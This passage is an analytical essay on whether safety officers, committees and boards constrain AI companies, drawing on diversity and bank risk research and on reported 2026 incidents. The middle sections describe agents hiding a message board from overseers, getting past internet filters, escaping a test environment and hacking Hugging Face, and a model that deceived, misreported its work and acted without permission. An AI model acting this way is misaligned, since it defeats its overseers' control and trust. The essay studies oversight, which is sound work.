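### What officers and committees do

Knowing how these posts work would make it easier to judge whether they would succeed elsewhere. Dobbin and Kalev's *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces* draws on interviews with HR managers, diversity managers and line managers at 89 firms in and around four American cities.

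The diversity managers said their main job was to keep other managers focused on the goal. At one electronics company, executives at headquarters spent 10% to 15% of their time on diversity, while managers in the units that designed and built its products spent less than 3%. One diversity manager said she kept asking "why this person, why not that person?" when somebody passed over women and minorities for a job.

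A line manager at a food company said that if he had the chance to hire six women as delivery drivers and chose none, he would have to explain it. He said he might have good reasons, but being asked "keeps you honest". His account is more persuasive than the diversity managers', because they have an interest in believing that their work matters.

The questions depended on good figures. A diversity manager at another food company tracked promotions and hiring every month, so she could see which units had a problem and ask about it without waiting for a complaint.

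Committees had less chance to watch daily decisions but more power to change them, because their members often ran departments. At the accounting firm Deloitte, the chief executive chaired a task force on why women were leaving. Managers could choose their own methods, but each office had to write a yearly plan, set goals for the same measures and report its results, which the firm sent to every other office. Deloitte's number of women partners in the United States rose from 88 in 1993 to 246 in 1999. This is only one firm, and it was also growing, so other things probably contributed.

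At Northmere, a safety committee could require each product team to report how many of its models' tools were untested. The head of product might ignore a memo from the safety officer but be embarrassed to report the worst figure at a meeting every month. If the committee consisted of junior staff, he could send a deputy and change nothing.

### People who expect to explain a decision

Companies often respond to a failure by adding a rule. *Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) examined several personnel rules that employers had hoped would prevent biased decisions, including job tests for managers, performance ratings and grievance procedures, at 816 workplaces. After employers introduced the job tests, however, the odds of holding a management job fell significantly for six of the seven groups that the study treats as underrepresented.

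They attribute the falls to managers resisting rules that restrict their judgement. For example, a manager may test strangers but hire a friend without the test. Differences in test scores don't seem to explain the falls, because average scores vary a lot between groups while the falls were of similar size. The study did not observe managers bypassing the test, though earlier case studies had found examples. At Northmere, a product manager who resents a compulsory safety test might call his launch a "pilot" so that the rule doesn't apply.

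The rules worked better when there was a monitor. Dobbin and colleagues tested whether each of two kinds of monitor, a diversity manager and government oversight of contractors, changed the effect of each of five rules on eight groups, which made 80 comparisons. Twenty-seven showed a significant improvement in diversity and three showed a significant decline, while chance alone would produce about four significant results in total.

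In many cases, the monitor only stopped a rule from doing harm. The harmful effects of job tests disappeared where the employer had a government contract. They also mostly disappeared where the employer had a diversity manager, but not for Black men and women. Grievance procedures still had mixed effects where there was a diversity manager, as Black men gained while white women, Hispanic women and Asian men lost ground.

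Personnel rules worked better at employers that the government might review, but an actual review did not make them work any better. This suggests that people were responding to the possibility of being questioned. In laboratory experiments, people similarly check their own reasoning more carefully when they expect to justify a decision. An auditor who could ask an AI company about any release at short notice might therefore do more good than one who visits at the same time each year.

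Having both monitors did not make either more effective, but each seemed to have its own effect. Supporters of the three lines model could therefore still want both.

Some measures did well without any monitor. When employers sent managers to recruit women at colleges, the odds rose for six of the seven underrepresented groups, typically by about 10%. Dobbin and colleagues suggest that managers come to support a goal after helping to pursue it. Northmere could similarly have product managers spend a day attacking their own model with the testers. If they helped to find the danger, they might be less inclined to treat it as someone else's objection.

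Emilio Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) gives more direct evidence about scrutiny, from one large company. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad had been receiving smaller rewards than white American-born men with the same performance ratings. The company then made managers answer for their pay decisions and made those decisions more visible inside the firm, and the gap shrank afterwards. A study of one company can't easily rule out other causes, but the result matches what the diversity managers described.

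A reviewer can also introduce new mistakes. Roberson and colleagues describe an earlier study of 8,898 employees at a private organisation, which found bias both when supervisors recommended pay rises and when HR could approve or reject them. Northmere's advisory group could similarly share the product team's optimism and add a second approval based on it.

### Officers who made little difference, or made things worse

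The evidence from universities is less encouraging. *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (Bradley and colleagues, 2018) examined American universities that had appointed a chief diversity officer. Many were already hiring more academics from underrepresented groups, and the study found no significant evidence that the appointment increased such hiring beyond the existing trend.

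The officers may still have had some effect, since academic jobs come up slowly and a small effect would be hard to see. But they would plausibly do less than diversity managers in companies, because academic departments largely choose their own staff. A chief diversity officer may therefore have little influence over hiring, despite an impressive title. A chief AI safety officer with no say over releases would be in much the same position.

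Banks are a closer comparison with AI companies, because their risk officers try to prevent rare and very expensive failures. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

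Cautious directors might both pay a risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer may not fully explain the bank's results. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a strong internal function goes with better results when conditions become dangerous. It also measures the officer's standing, not just whether the bank had one.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks held more of the new and complex derivatives that later proved dangerous after they appointed chief risk officers. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or an interest rate.

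The first is that many of the risk officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, and believed that the new derivatives could help. They therefore had professional reasons to encourage some of the trading that a regulator might have expected them to limit. An AI company could have the same problem if it hires a safety officer who sees her job as finding a way to release every model.

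The second is that traders may have become less careful once someone else was officially responsible for risk. The researchers compare this to moral licensing, where people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly. Appointing a safety officer could have the same effect at Northmere.

The two bank studies are compatible because they examined different things. Ellul and Yerramilli compared the power and independence of a bank's risk function with its losses and bad loans, while Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened to derivatives after a bank appointed a risk officer. A high-ranking risk officer and an active board committee could reduce a bank's losses even if creating the post usually made traders less careful. A company that copied only the job title would then make its staff less careful without doing much to reduce its losses.

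### How far this carries over to AI safety

The greatest difficulty is that serious AI failures are rare. If ten companies each have a 5% chance of a disaster every year, they should expect about five disasters between them over ten years, or two or three if safety committees halve the risk. But even if the committees achieved nothing, the companies would have two or fewer about one time in eight by luck. The diversity researchers had yearly counts from hundreds of workplaces and still found it hard to separate the effects of some programmes from chance.

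Indirect measures, such as unanswered alarms, would give Northmere's officer something to ask about every month. Having that seems to be a large part of why diversity managers were effective. But the share of women in management was those managers' goal, or close to it, and no count of tests or alarms measures safety that directly.

The goal also has to be specific enough for someone to notice a failure. Roberson and colleagues describe diversity programmes at public agencies that covered many attributes, including work style and experience, without concentrating on particular groups. Minority employees at those agencies had lower promotion rates. A Northmere committee responsible for "safe and beneficial AI" might spend its meetings on how politely chatbots respond, whereas one responsible for testing every tool before release would have less freedom to stray from its task.

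The finding that officers need authority probably applies to AI safety too. The same need appears in the Deloitte case, in the banks with strong risk functions and perhaps in the universities where officers made little difference. But the diversity managers mostly questioned people below the top of the company, about decisions in which it had little to lose. A company loses much less by choosing a different candidate for a management job than by delaying a model for two months. The diversity studies are therefore better evidence about a safety officer's influence over a product manager than about her influence over the chief executive.

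Scrutiny by colleagues may transfer less well to AI safety. Most managers can follow an argument about whether a colleague overlooked a good candidate, but far fewer can judge whether two successful attacks out of ten make a model dangerous. A committee could embarrass the head of product for missing a deadline but still accept his confident, mistaken explanation of a test result. At least one member would need enough technical knowledge and time with the model to challenge that explanation.

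Outside review is supported by the most varied evidence, since reviews and lawsuits changed who became a manager and workplace inspections reduced injuries. The diversity results suggest that companies can also do better between reviews when they expect another one. That depends on people believing that a reviewer might come and would understand what the review turned up. Northmere's product managers would have little reason to change their behaviour if the inspector could read the safety plan but not the test results.

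## Whether AI companies' arrangements have held when safety was costly

The diversity studies are weak evidence about how Northmere's chief executive, who has a lot to lose from a delay, would act. Better evidence comes from a few public cases in which safety required real AI companies to give up money, staff or time. Some companies closed their safety teams. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive but failed to keep him out, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and in 2026 both companies stopped work that they had planned to continue.

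### Teams that companies closed

Between 2022 and 2024, four large technology companies closed or dispersed teams whose job was to make AI fairer or safer.

| Team | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's machine learning ethics team | Elon Musk's new management dismissed most of it in November 2022 | No public successor |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Microsoft cut it from about 30 people at its peak to seven in 2022, and closed it in March 2023 | The Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules |
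| Meta's Responsible AI team | Meta split it up in November 2023 | Most members moved to teams building generative AI |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders resigned | Members joined other research teams |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its leader resigned | Members joined other teams |

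Executives could close all five teams, and none of the teams could veto a release. But the first two closures are weaker evidence than they look, because either team could have been closed without being singled out. Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff that week, and Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs.

There is more evidence about Microsoft. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a 2022 meeting in which a vice-president told the team that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI and had kept the office that writes the rules. Former members said that their job had been to turn those rules into product decisions. Northmere would be in a similar position if it kept its safety framework but dismissed the engineers building the monitor.

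Moving safety staff into product teams, as Meta did, could help because they would hear about a new tool before anyone attached it to a model. But they would also work for the executive who sets the launch date, and outsiders can't tell how much of their time still goes to safety.

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually concrete commitment, promising its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team lasted ten months. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests and never gave it the promised share. OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received. Because the promise had no yearly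 minimum, OpenAI could provide little in the early years without clearly breaking it.

Later that month the board set up a safety and security committee, which at first included Sam Altman. The committee supervises safety work and has more power than the safety team OpenAI had just lost, but it can't replace the research that team did.

OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reports that an executive in charge of both would replace him. That executive could delay a dangerous training run without persuading another department, but would also want the research to go quickly. The European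 Commission's chapter keeps the two jobs apart for this reason.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had the clear legal right to dismiss Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

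Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. Many also owned shares they hoped to sell soon at a high price. Although the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, it needed these employees to run the company.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the chief executive's dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. The directors weren't trying to stop a dangerous model, so the case doesn't show whether a board can protect safety against a popular chief executive.

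Trust and safety are harder to separate than the reviewers suggested. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers dealt with this.

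I think a narrower power would be more likely to hold. A committee that halts one release gives employees much less reason to revolt than a board that dismisses their chief executive. The committee would also need to explain its decision, which the 2023 board barely did. OpenAI's Foundation now has a committee with this power, but there is no public case of it halting a release against Altman's wishes.

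### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that the company then "dialed back" this language. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

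Anthropic's procedure allows this change with the board's approval, so nobody had to be overruled to make it. The board consults the company's trust first, but the trustees' advice is not public.

Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It had also found its tests less conclusive than it hoped, because a model could look too capable to call safe but not be clearly dangerous. It had expected governments to turn policies like its own into rules for all AI companies, but they mostly hadn't.

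These are serious reasons, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when rivals don't pause, and the new version removes it in that situation. Critics also worry that several companies could each point to the others as a reason not to pause.

Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. He also thought the change showed that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

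In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the promise openly rather than keeping the wording and interpreting it more loosely. The old policy had also led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with dangerous weapons. So Anthropic followed the policy when it could build the safeguards in time, but changed it before it ever required a long pause.

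Other companies had already given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly and still protect people better than that competitor does. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would be fully effective only if everyone adopted them.

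A company can also rewrite its rules after discovering that they were too weak. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was adding stronger monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development, after learning in July how much it needed them.

### The test that staff could have stopped

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed that an AI agent was using a shared software store as a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided that the evaluation could continue.

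On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for this response hadn't realised the message board existed or understood why it mattered. The agents had created a new message board by 8 July, and three days later they were breaking into Hugging Face.

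The on-call staff had the power to stop the evaluation but chose not to. Nothing public suggests that an executive pressed them to continue or that they were protecting a launch date. The case looks more like BP's refineries than Northmere's release decision, because some people knew about the danger while others with more authority did not. Supporters of a safety culture could reasonably cite it, as could supporters of a named owner, who would want one person to have received both the May report and the June alarm.

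OpenAI also had a monitor that examined its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The choice of which work to monitor was therefore an important safety decision, though whoever made it may not have seen it that way. That person has not been publicly identified.

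Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June, they would have needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The change seems to me an improvement, provided that nobody punishes engineers for pausing an expensive experiment over a false alarm.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its account doesn't identify these people by name or job title.

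Outside researchers have examined only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look at events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates exclude the observations in May, the alarm in June and the outage on 4 July. The researchers could explain a great deal about how the agents behaved, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to examine why its staff let the tests continue.

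### OpenAI's pauses

After OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it stopped research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

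OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to its research. The total cost is unknown, but experts told Fortune that the computing costs of investigating the attack alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The pause was limited, and smaller training runs continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

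OpenAI's safety framework gave it a separate reason to slow down. The framework requires adequate safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company has no plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level in its ability to attack computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

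OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and concluded that the safeguards were now good enough to release the model.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought OpenAI should have acted sooner, because the models in the July attack may already have reached a level at which the company's own rules required a pause. The unreleased model behind most of the attack had found unknown security flaws and used them against another company without a person directing it, which closely resembles OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI locked that model away afterwards, but it described Astra as the first model it had placed at the Critical level, so it apparently never gave the earlier model that label.

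In its two accounts of the pause, OpenAI doesn't name the officer or committee that ordered it. In its first statement about the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. The committee therefore had an active role, but outsiders can't tell whether it demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Altman defended the pause in public, so the committee probably didn't impose it on him against his will.

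OpenAI was already getting outside attention when it paused training, so we can't tell from the pause what it would have done otherwise. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. CyberScoop reports that in August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post that day described the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

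The Astra slowdown is better evidence that internal rules can hold. OpenAI's own tests raised the concern, its framework specified the required response, and the company announced the result itself. But the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, when ignoring the framework would have been unusually risky.

On 20 July OpenAI described an earlier case in which it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

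In September, despite the August safeguards, an agent got past OpenAI's internet filters and used a public chatbot. The company then said it would temporarily halt training of its top models on tasks that involve outside tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run only a few weeks earlier. The second halt suggests that the first changes were inadequate and that the company was willing to stop again.

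### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The new model was more deceptive than Astra and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

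OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case to Northmere's. OpenAI had planned to launch the model within weeks, and somebody could have explained away the test result because the model hadn't attacked anyone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", which suggests a fairly close decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

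The timing made the decision more damaging to OpenAI's business. News of it came out on the day Anthropic launched a competing model and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

However, some things made OpenAI's decision easier. Customers dislike a model that misreports its work or does things they didn't ask for, so the release might also have hurt its business. OpenAI could keep the underlying model and train it further, and it had cleared the original Astra for release at the start of the month. Northmere would lose more by delaying, because its model works well and the danger falls mainly on other people.

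Jain explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Formally, it was up to Altman or his delegate. Altman had publicly supported slower AI development earlier that month, so he may not have needed much persuading.

OpenAI had already decided to shelve its newest model when the Wall Street Journal published the story, so the press didn't force the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it only afterwards. But OpenAI was under pressure from elsewhere. Florida had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

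### Anthropic's halted tests

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's reaction was in one respect more responsible than most companies' would be, because it reported a problem that might have embarrassed only OpenAI. But the disclosures came after a competitor's failure had become public, so they are weak evidence that internal checks alone would have led to the same result. The pause may also have required less sacrifice than usual, because OpenAI was holding back some of its own training at about the same time.

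The halt should have tested Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Judging whether the officer passed would require knowing whether they asked for the halt, agreed to it or were simply told about it.

### People who left, returned or lost their jobs

Several safety staff have left OpenAI since the summer. At the start of October, David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for its major releases, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture broken. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) also reports that Aleksander Madry, the first leader of OpenAI's preparedness team, announced that month that he was returning because safety had to become a central priority.

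Madry will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who says he asked Madry back to help with questions about the pace of AI progress. This puts an experienced advocate for safety close to the top of the company, but the role doesn't appear to give him the right to stop a release. OpenAI had moved him from preparedness to a role focused on AI reasoning in mid-2024.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking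 out".

The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned internally about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have good reasons to protect its designs even when researchers who think it is ignoring a danger have good reasons to ask an outsider. Outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair without the evidence from the investigation. Fair or not, it may make colleagues with similar worries more cautious.

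Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic and not in a safety post, resigned in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026)).

Resignations are hard to interpret. People leave for better jobs as well as on principle, and a frustrated safety leader who stays may be more worrying than one who leaves. A resignation is more informative when the person gives specific reasons, as Leike did when he wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power.

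### What a handful of public cases can show

The decisions that outsiders see are not a representative sample. Dismissed staff talk to reporters, and companies tend to publicise their own caution. But a safety officer who privately persuades an executive to wait two weeks has little reason to tell the public, and so does an executive who ignores a safety officer's advice.

OpenAI's record contains a likely example of each kind of hidden decision. The company might never have explained why GPT-6.1 Astra didn't appear if the Wall Street Journal hadn't found out. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue became public only because the agents went on to attack another company; if they had stopped, the episode would have looked like any other false alarm.

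Counting the public successes and failures therefore doesn't give a reliable success rate. Suppose Northmere's advisers object to 20 decisions in a year, and the chief executive accepts 18 of the objections. If one of the other two decisions leads to an accident, outsiders will see that one override and none of the 18 objections he accepted. A rival whose advisers never object might look much safer.

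The cases mainly show what can happen. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped expensive work before any court or regulator ordered them to, which is evidence against the view that their arrangements are entirely for show. But the pauses of 2026 came during a summer of public scandal, and the executives in charge supported them. There is no public case of a safety officer, advisory group or committee stopping a release that a frontier developer's chief executive wanted.

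That absence has at least two possible explanations. Chief executives may usually give way before a dispute becomes formal, in which case a veto could be working well without anyone using it. Or chief executives may usually get what they want, and advisers learn to object only when they expect to win. Telling these apart would require knowing what the advisers recommended and what the chief executive then did, including the many times nothing went wrong.

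## How to tell whether assigned responsibility is real

Northmere's files would show what its advisory group recommended and what the chief executive then did, but very few people can read them. A customer can read only the safety framework on the company's website. An expert reviewer can also send the company questions, an auditor can ask for records and interview staff, and a prosecutor can demand emails. People with more access can more easily tell whether a post carries real power, but they examine fewer companies and publish less of what they find.

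### Scoring published policies

METR found that published frameworks commonly include promises of internal and external oversight. Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much detail twelve companies provide to support such promises, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the latest revision of their study, from 2026, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

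A company can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It scores 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with only minor gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

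Governance counts for a quarter of the overall score. Decision-making makes up 25% of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight by the board or a similar body make up 20% each, culture 10%, and transparency 5%.

One post has little effect on the total score, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shows. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, one of six equally weighted criteria under advice and challenge. The officer therefore adds 12.5 points (a sixth of 75) to that category, out of Anthropic's 39. The category is a fifth of governance, so the officer accounts for 2.5 of Anthropic's 49 points for governance and about 0.6 of the 34 points in its overall score.

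The officer also helped Anthropic to get 50% on a separate criterion about who owns each risk. (Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer owns the risks or only advises on them.) If Anthropic abolished the post and lost all its credit on both criteria, its overall score would fall by only about 1.4 points. Anyone who wants to know who is responsible should therefore look at the separate criteria:

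| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners for each main risk | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Committee advising managers | 10% | 90% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Board committee for risk | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
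| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 25% |

Across the twelve companies, the median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft got the highest mark for internal audit because its existing independent audit covers the framework. It is unclear whether those auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow the procedure.

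A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every governance criterion would score 75% on governance, while the median company scores 20%. This gap is larger than the gaps for identifying, analysing or treating risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because AI companies could adopt methods of governing risk that banks, airlines and nuclear plants worked out long ago. This is encouraging, but Northmere could also score more than three times the median by rewriting a document, without giving anybody new powers.

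### When the text and the company disagree

xAI shows how far a score can depart from what a company does. It got 58% for risk culture, the second-highest mark of the twelve, partly because its framework describes the dangers of AI frankly and promises to protect whistleblowers. Yet xAI also promised to share its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

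A careful company may publish very little, so judging companies by what they publish can also underrate them. Smaller companies may also find it easier to promise a lot. Companies outside the five leading developers have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises.

SaferAI, which produced the study, has a conflict of interest in one case. It helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall and second on governance. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its marks.

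The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's are for its May 2025 policy, before a rewrite removed its promise to pause. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026. The table therefore describes roughly where the frameworks stood at the end of 2025.

Scoring published text works best for comparing two versions of the same policy. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's August 2025 revision changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. An outsider can spot these changes without access to either company. The changes make it harder to show later that somebody broke a promise, though they don't prove that anyone inside became less careful. Neither company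 gave a clear reason for its changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had withdrawn its promise to pause.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The *AI Safety Index* uses a wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected policies, test results, research papers and news reports on nine companies up to 3 June. It also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the companies in six areas, though not every reviewer graded every area.

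For governance and accountability, the average grades were:

- Anthropic: B
- OpenAI: C
- Google DeepMind: C-
- Meta: D+
- Alibaba Cloud: D-
- Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral: F

These grades are only limited evidence about named owners, because three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Clear ownership of risks counts towards a separate grade for safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI a C+. For that grade, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the Institute's own reviewers did the grading. If the index and the twelve-framework study agree about a company's risk owners, it is partly because they share source material.

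The reviewers also choose their own weights. Suppose Northmere earned an A (4.0) for its legal structure but, having no whistleblowing policy, an F (0) on the other three indicators. A reviewer who weighted all four equally would give it 1.0, a D. One who gave the legal structure half the weight would give it 2.0, a C. Experts may well have good reasons for such choices, but the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can see how much the panel disagreed.

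A low grade can simply reflect a lack of information, as with the scores for whistleblowing policies. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Alibaba Cloud got a better grade than all three, despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower.

The Institute is not neutral either, because it campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed this statement and whether it answered the Institute's survey. Both affect the grade for information sharing, not the one for governance, but a careful company could still lose marks for disagreeing with the campaign.

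Experts can compare a company's promises with its actions, as the Institute's reviewers did for whistleblowers at Meta, but they can only use information that has become public. The Institute stopped collecting evidence a few days after an OpenAI team noticed its agents' message board. Outsiders didn't know about the board, and the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Within six weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

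The reviewers did notice a related weakness. OpenAI had told the Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so that period went largely unexamined. The reviewers saw that something might go wrong during that time, but they did not know that it already had.

### Standards and certificates

An assessor inside the company can use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) to decide what to look for. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", a company should document who does what and how they communicate, train the people involved, and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks.

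Northmere could use this list to discover that nobody is responsible for tools added after testing. The company could also tick every item itself. The framework has no score or pass mark, and the Institute doesn't send anybody to check, so a claim that a company follows the framework is only as reliable as the person making it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes further because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The standard covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks it uses to control its AI work. Senior managers must assign responsibilities and authority, and tell staff about them. The company must also carry out internal audits, review the results and correct any problems they find. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

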